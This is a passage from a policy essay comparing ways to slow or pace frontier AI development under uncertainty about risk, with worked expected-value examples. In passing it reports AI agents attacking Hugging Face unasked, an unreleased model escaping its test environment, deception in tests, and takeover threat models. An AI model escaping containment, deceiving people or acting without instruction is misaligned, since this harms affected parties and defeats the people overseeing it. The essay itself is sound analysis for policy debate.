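But Aschenbrenner's argument depends on people having time to become richer, demand more protection and get it. That may be realistic over 50 years of economic growth, but it is much less so over an 18-month takeoff in which a handful of companies decide how much to spend on safety. The argument is therefore more persuasive against delaying AI for a century than against delaying it for two years.

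### How fast safety research reduces risk

Every result here depends on how much risk a year of safety research removes, which nobody had measured when Gan wrote. Amodei argues that today's models have made safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago. This is plausible, since researchers now have capable systems to study and use in their work, but it is not an estimate of how much risk a year of research removes.

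Gan's figure of 8.3 percent a month depends on the AI Futures Project's judgement that independent assessors would lower the chance of catastrophe to 40 percent. If the project had estimated 60 percent instead, the same method would give 3.6 percent a month, and getting under the same cap would take at least 31 months, more than the 30 available. Whether the two promises are compatible therefore depends on one group's guess about the effect of a policy that nobody has tried.

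Measuring the rate will be difficult. Halving how often a model deceives its users in tests halves the risk of catastrophe only if the deception in tests has the same causes as the deception that could lead to catastrophe. A rise in incidents would also be hard to interpret, because it can happen even when safety research is productive. In Gan's full-speed scenario, safety research works as well as assumed throughout, yet the monthly hazard rises about 250-fold because the models become dangerous faster than the research can protect against them. To learn how productive the research is, researchers would have to compare models of similar capability that had received different amounts of safety work.

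## Policies meant to work across a range of estimates

A plan built on a guess about how fast safety research reduces risk may turn out badly wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose measures that make sense at both high and low estimates of the risk, and they set out a programme for this in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025).

### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the economy because people had to reorganise their work around them. They expect AI to spread at a similar pace, and they expect people to control it by ordinary means, such as audits, monitoring, limits on what a system can access and switches that shut it down when something goes wrong. They call the risk of an AI takeover speculative, meaning that nobody knows whether it is above zero.

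One proposed programme is *resilience*, or improving society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Governments would strengthen defences against cyberattacks and epidemics, hire technical staff, protect whistleblowers and collect reports of incidents. Much of this is worth doing even if AI never causes a disaster, because cyberattacks and epidemics happen without it.

They reject restrictions that keep powerful AI in a few hands, such as licences or bans on open models. They argue that such rules become harder to enforce as models get cheaper to build, and that a society relying on a few companies' safeguards is vulnerable everywhere when one of them fails.

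The objection, which a reader raised under their earlier essay, is that a policy for all estimates must also work if the risk is high. Suppose resilience costs 5 units, prevents 8 units of ordinary harm and removes a tenth of the probability p of a catastrophe that would cost 1,000. It is worth 3 + 100p, which is positive whatever p is. Now suppose pacing costs 50 units and halves the remaining risk. Adding it to resilience is worth

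0.5 × 0.9p × 1,000 − 50 = 450p − 50,

which is positive when p is above 11 percent. Someone who puts the risk at 3 percent should adopt resilience and stop there, while someone who puts it at 30 percent should adopt both. So the resilience measures are sensible at any estimate, but refusing to add restrictions is sensible only at low ones.

Supporting open models is also a doubtful choice if the risk is high. Defenders can use these models, but nobody can recall the weights after a company publishes them.

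Short timelines are a further problem because hospitals and power companies need years to prepare. Narayanan and Kapoor expect them to have those years, but an AI company can use its own models for research without waiting for hospitals to adopt them. If those models can replace its researchers in 2027, the slow spread of AI through the rest of the economy offers little protection.

### The evidence dilemma

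The *International AI Safety Report*, written by about a hundred experts for some thirty governments, describes an "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early, on little evidence, may adopt measures that prove ineffective or unnecessary. If it waits for stronger evidence, it may be unprepared for the danger or too late to prevent it.

*Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani et al., 2025) argues that governments should base AI rules on scientific evidence and encourage more of it through testing before release, monitoring afterwards and legal protection for outside researchers. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) warns that demanding strong evidence first can delay action for years. Tobacco companies, for example, called for more research long after there was good evidence that smoking caused cancer. Much of the evidence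 about frontier AI comes from the companies that sell it, and harms that have already happened are easier to study. The paper therefore recommends that the first AI rules produce evidence, and lists 15 measures, including incident reporting, registration of models and independent risk assessment.

The two camps largely agree about collecting evidence. They disagree about what should happen in the meantime, which is the burden-of-proof question again.

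Evidence is worth collecting over a very wide range of estimates. In the earlier two-column example, full speed was worth 400 units if AI is safe and −1,000 if it is dangerous, pacing was worth 350 and −300, and halting was worth 0 either way. A government that learned the truth first would go at full speed if AI is safe and halt if it isn't. Compared with choosing on today's information, learning the truth is worth 10 units at a 1 percent chance of danger, 125 at 30 percent and 20 at 95 percent. If collecting the evidence reduces the payoff by 5 units, it is worth doing at any probability of danger from 0.5 to 98.75 percent. If there is an even chance of getting the evidence in time, the range is still 1 to 97.5 percent.

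Evidence is useless if it arrives too late, and it may also be poor. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that anyone can specify a risk report that a determined company couldn't game. He points out that Anthropic wrote a framework for SB 53 separate from the policy it actually follows. Anthropic's own reports run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei admitted that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

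Amodei wants to solve this with *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside a company with roughly an employee's access. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to admit them. According to Zvi, the companies have so far given less access than they promised, partly because they want to protect their trade secrets. A weak audit could do harm if a minister treats a passing result as proof of safety and drops other protections.

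Amodei's requests show how quickly the evidence can change. In January 2026, he thought transparency laws were the right place to start (SiliconANGLE, 2026). By June, he considered the evidence of AI's power and risk "undeniable" (The Context, *Dario Rewrites the AI Policy Debate Around 'the Exponential'*, 2026). He then asked for mandatory tests for dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). In September he called for slower development, and in November for a legal speed limit.

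Few legislatures could respond quickly enough. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog notes that Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act about eight months after Enron collapsed, which was fast, and that agencies usually need another 12 to 24 months to write detailed rules. At that speed, if Congress found the evidence convincing in June 2026, rules would take effect between February 2028 and February 2029.

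### Threshold commitments

Governments and companies can also agree on a response before the evidence arrives. In a *threshold commitment*, a developer promises to put specified safeguards in place before going further if a model reaches a given capability, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon. People who disagree about when that will happen can support the same commitment, because it requires little of the developer until the capability appears.

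Developers often can't tell whether a model has reached a capability threshold that calls for stronger protections. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stronger protections because it could not rule out that the model needed them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) also treats that model as "High" in cybersecurity as a precaution. In August 2026, Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* reported that OpenAI "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the next level, "Critical". OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, and confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September.

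"Cannot rule out" is a sensible standard when safeguards impose little burden. Suppose a model with the dangerous capability would cause an expected loss of 100 units, and safeguards that impose a loss of 5 units would prevent it. The safeguards are worthwhile if the chance that the model has the capability is above 5 percent. If the only effective safeguard is to stop development, at a loss of 50 units, the chance has to be above 50 percent. A company can therefore consistently accept precautionary safeguards while demanding more evidence for a pause.

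The commitment to stop turned out to be the weakest part. Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy said it would pause if it couldn't make a model adequately safe. The new version dropped that pledge. Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. A good argument for the change is that a careful company that stops alone may leave the frontier to careless ones. But it also lets Anthropic keep going when the race is close, which is when every company has most reason to cut corners.

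A threshold commitment works best if safeguards exist, tests can detect the capability in time, and the same rule binds rivals. It is inadequate if AI advances so fast that a model passes two thresholds before anyone has prepared for even one. OpenAI gave its first Critical rating seven months after its first High rating in cybersecurity.

### Four ways to pace development

Pacing means controlling the speed of AI development itself. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project describe four ways the US government could do this.

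The simplest option is a temporary pause in which AI companies use all their computing power to serve customers. They would still earn money but could not train better models. The government could order this almost immediately. Lifland and colleagues see it as a stopgap.

Another option is to require AI companies to devote minimum shares of their computing power to certain uses, for example 70 percent to customers and 25 percent to safety research, which leaves at most 5 percent for making AI more capable. Because safety research and capability research are hard to tell apart, companies would have to publish nearly all the research done with the safety share. A company that used the safety share to improve its models would pay for the research while its rivals got the results for free.

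The government could instead bar companies from using a model for AI research until nine months after it finished training. This rule would slow research only slightly if AI adds little to its speed. For example, if the newest model makes research 15 percent faster and a nine-month-old one makes it 10 percent faster, the rule slows research by about 4 percent. If the newest model makes research ten times as fast and the old one doubles its speed, the rule slows it by 80 percent. Of the pacing proposals, this one depends least on knowing whether AI will soon improve itself, because those who doubt it have little reason to oppose the rule and those who fear it have good reason to support it.

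The fourth option, which Lifland and colleagues consider ideal, is a cap on the existential risk that each company may create, for example 1 percent a month. They judge that regulation could reduce the chance of an AI takeover to 40 percent without giving China the lead. Three companies that each created a 1 percent risk every month for 18 months would together create a 42 percent chance of takeover. If the slowdown stretched the period to 30 months, the same cap would allow a 59 percent chance, so the government would have to lower the cap to 0.57 percent a month to keep the total at 40 percent.

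Lifland and colleagues admit that a risk of 1 percent a month is enormous. American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance per flight-hour of a failure that could destroy an aircraft. The cap would allow about a 1 in 73,000 chance per hour, roughly 14,000 times as high, of a disaster that could kill everyone. Even this cap could be hard to meet during very rapid progress.

### Enforcing a cap on a disputed risk

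Under the AI Futures plan, independent assessors with access to each company would estimate its risk for the coming period, and the government would use a weighted average of their estimates. A company could choose how to stay under the cap, for example by slowing down, using a safer but less efficient design, or withdrawing a model that misbehaved.

Whether the average exceeds the cap would depend heavily on how much weight each assessor's estimate gets. An assessor who expects a 75 percent chance of takeover at full speed would estimate the risk from each of three companies at about 2.6 percent a month over 18 months. One who expects a 5 percent chance would estimate it at about 0.1 percent a month and would see no reason to slow down. The weighted average of the two exceeds the cap only if the more worried assessor has more than 37 percent of the weight. Whoever appoints the assessors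 can therefore largely decide whether the cap restricts anyone.

Experience won't show which assessor is right, at least not soon. If three companies each ran a 1 percent risk of takeover each month for a year, there would still be a 70 percent chance that no takeover would occur. At 0.1 percent a month, the chance would be 96 percent. A year without a takeover is therefore only weak evidence for the lower figure, and if a takeover did occur, nobody could use the evidence afterward.

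A government could ask assessors to forecast events that would leave people able to respond, such as a model gaining unauthorised access to a data centre within three months. It could give more weight to assessors who forecast well, although that skill may not carry over to forecasting a takeover. It could also enforce rules about things that auditors can check, such as how much computing power a company uses for research. Gan's analysis of caps assumes that assessors can state the hazard. Gan lists what a regulator must observe to apply each rule, and only the cap requires observing the hazard itself.

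That leaves the cap open to political abuse. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that a hostile government could use the assessors' judgements to punish a company it disliked, and that nobody could prove bias. Fixed rules on computing power are cruder, but violations are easier to prove. Until assessors have a track record, risk estimates are probably best used to decide how strict those rules should be.

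Lifland and colleagues are confident that aggressive pacing should begin once the automated coder arrives, but they disagree about whether to start sooner. If the automated coder is 20 years away, pacing now would delay benefits without adding much time in the dangerous period. They all favour trying moderate versions straight away, so that auditors know what to do later.

### Amodei's case for slowing down

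Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second is that a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

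He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time couldn't act coherently or deceive people in any significant way. Studying them to understand dangerous AI was like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. Today's models are far more informative, and he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He proposes embedded evaluators, coordination among companies in democratic countries and, as far as possible, an agreement with authoritarian governments.

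In November he asked Congress for more. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* ("OpenAI proposes limiting how far AI can surpass people") reports that under the proposal, public agencies or licensed testers could block a model's training or release. A company would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor. Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

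The mathematician Häggström, who wants development to stop, considers a 14-day wait for each generation of models absurdly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that six more generations separate the start of rapid self-improvement from extremely dangerous AI. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months, close to the extra year or two that Amodei wants. The real delay would be shorter in both cases, because researchers could continue with older models while they waited.

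### The pauses of 2026

Companies slowed some of their work in 2026. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, at what the company called a "real competitive cost".

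Anthropic moved the main training run of its next model from November to January and stopped the general release of new frontier models. The Straits Times reports that the company used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes that smaller research projects continued, so the company made up part of the delay.

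These pauses show that a company can stop a training run without collapsing, but they are weaker evidence that companies will restrain themselves when doing so harms them. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, observes that Anthropic released its most important products on schedule and that nobody outside the company had seen the original November date. The blogger accepts that there was some delay, because Anthropic had already disclosed one of more than a month in its share prospectus, where a false statement would be legally risky. But Anthropic alone decides when the work is good enough to resume.

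OpenAI complains that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow similar standards. On the same day as Amodei's second essay, it proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, and prove that safeguards are adequate before crossing each threshold. Diario TI points out that the plan gives governments no specific role and doesn't say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that cheated. Amodei wants legal requirements instead. He is right that a voluntary agreement is least likely to restrain the company most tempted to break it, though laboratories could start one sooner than Congress could pass a law.

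### What governments have accepted

In September, President Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Alberto also quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and keep China out of global governance.

Both governments have accepted some measures. Amodei notes that the White House has set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and that its voluntary accord with the leading companies recommends outside evaluation. European Union law already requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them and report serious incidents. Governments have thus been most willing to accept measures that gather information, which people can support whether they put the risk at 1 percent or 50 percent. There is much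 less agreement about measures that would slow a country's AI development.

### The case for a halt

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute give the best-known case for stopping in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Developers don't design an AI's goals line by line. They adjust billions of numbers until the system behaves well in training, which may produce goals they didn't intend. Evolution similarly favoured humans who liked energy-rich food, but their descendants invented sweeteners with no energy in them. They argue that an AI far more capable than people would pursue its own strange goals with resources that people need to live.

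Engineers usually learn from failures, but the decisive test of a superintelligence comes when it is already strong enough to defeat humanity, so methods that worked on weaker systems must work on the first attempt. Yudkowsky and Soares think present methods are far from good enough, so they expect everyone to die if anyone uses them to build superintelligence. They want an international ban on building it, with inspectors monitoring even small clusters of advanced chips and governments prepared to destroy illegal data centres.

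If they are right about the risk, moderate measures are almost useless. In the earlier example, at a 95 percent chance of danger, pacing is better than halting only if it prevents at least 98 percent of the loss. Nobody has proposed a form of pacing that could plausibly do that.

Häggström's argument needs less confidence about the odds. He compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon, and argues that the driver should stop rather than slow to 50. Slowing down saves the driver only if the edge becomes visible while the car still has room to stop. Similarly, pacing AI development works only if a warning comes early enough for a government to act on it. If the rules take two years and the warning comes six months ahead, pacing alone will not be enough.

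Some proposals would stop development only under certain conditions. *Taking control* (2023) would cap computing power worldwide and allow critical experiments only if a company showed that the experiments kept the risk of extinction below an acceptable level. The Existential Risk Observatory proposes a treaty under which countries would pause when their AI safety institutes judged the risk unacceptable. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project's *Plan A* would delay superintelligence until 2040, with the United States and China cooperating. People who doubt the danger would have to concede less under these plans, but someone would still have to judge a disputed risk.

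A worldwide halt would give up enormous benefits, require intrusive inspections and hand great power to whoever enforced it. It would also get harder to maintain as better algorithms made smaller computing clusters dangerous. In the earlier example, a halt was the best choice only when the chance of danger was above 54 percent. Even at 60 percent, pacing was better if there was a small chance that halting would be disastrous. A halt in one country is much harder to defend than a halt everywhere. If dangerous AI is decades away, governments have time to negotiate a treaty and prepare inspections without stopping AI development yet.

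### The case for unrestrained development

The investor Marc Andreessen, in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), calls deaths that AI could have prevented a form of murder. His language is extreme, but any calculation should include the lives lost to delay. If advanced AI would halve the 62 million deaths that occur each year, delaying it by a year would lead to 31 million additional deaths, or 0.38 percent of everyone alive. If only people alive today count, and all count equally, the delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the probability of extinction by more than 0.38 percentage points. The median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament put the total risk of extinction by AI at 0.38 percent. On this count, someone who accepts that figure should oppose a one-year delay unless it would remove practically all of the risk.

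Supporters of speed add that restraint may fail because a rival could build the technology anyway, perhaps with less care, and use it to dominate others. Trump's remark about winning expresses this view. This argument is strongest if AI is safe enough to control, because winning would then be worthwhile.

Regulators also make mistakes. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI without discussing how to align the officials who would control it. He expects rules that only rich laboratories can afford to follow, which would protect them from competition. Officials may also keep a restriction long after the reason for it has gone, since voters can see accidents but can't see when a cure has been delayed.

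Some experts doubt that the danger is growing. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quotes Giansiracusa, who sees no cause for concern and expects AI simply to keep progressing. He accepts that AI writes more code, but takes this as evidence that AI is useful.

The case against delay weakens quickly as the estimated risk rises. Someone who accepts the AI experts' median of 3 percent should support a one-year delay if it removes at least an eighth of the risk, while someone at 30 percent should support it if it removes at least an eightieth. Earlier medicine would also mostly save older people. If they would gain 15 years each, compared with the 40 that an average person would lose in an extinction, the required reduction in risk falls from 0.38 to about 0.14 percentage points. Slowing frontier development also doesn't stop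 doctors from using existing models.

Worries about bad regulators better support simple, temporary rules than no rules. The argument that a country must race its rivals fails if nobody can control the system, because the country that builds it first doesn't win anything. Going faster also may not preserve a lead. Lifland and colleagues point out that American companies can't yet protect their models from foreign governments, so China might steal a powerful system soon after it is built.

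### How the policies compare

In the table, low risk means a chance of catastrophe of about 1 percent or less, and high risk means about 30 percent or more. Short timelines mean dangerous AI could arrive within about two years, and long timelines mean it is about 20 years away. The verdicts mainly reflect effects on people now alive. Including future generations makes caution more attractive in the low-risk columns.

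| Policy | Low risk, short timeline | Low risk, long timeline | High risk, short timeline | High risk, long timeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resilience | Good, but much of it comes late | Good | Good, but far from enough | Good, but not enough alone |
| Incident reporting and outside audits | Good if cheap | Good | Good if someone can act on the findings at once | Very good |
| Threshold commitments | Good if the safeguards are cheap | Good, and almost free for now | Good only if safeguards are ready and rivals are bound | Good if governments update the tests |
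| Waiting periods and age limits for models used in AI research | Some lost progress for little safety | Almost free | Good, and quick to introduce | Almost free now, valuable later |
| Cap on each company's risk | Rarely restricts anyone if assessors are accurate | Premature | Good in principle, but assessors may not be ready | Good once assessors have a record |
| Global halt | Costs more than it saves | Costs far more than it saves | Best at very high risk if countries can enforce it | Negotiate now, enforce when danger is closer |
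| No restrictions | Good | Good | Very bad | Tolerable now only if preparation continues |
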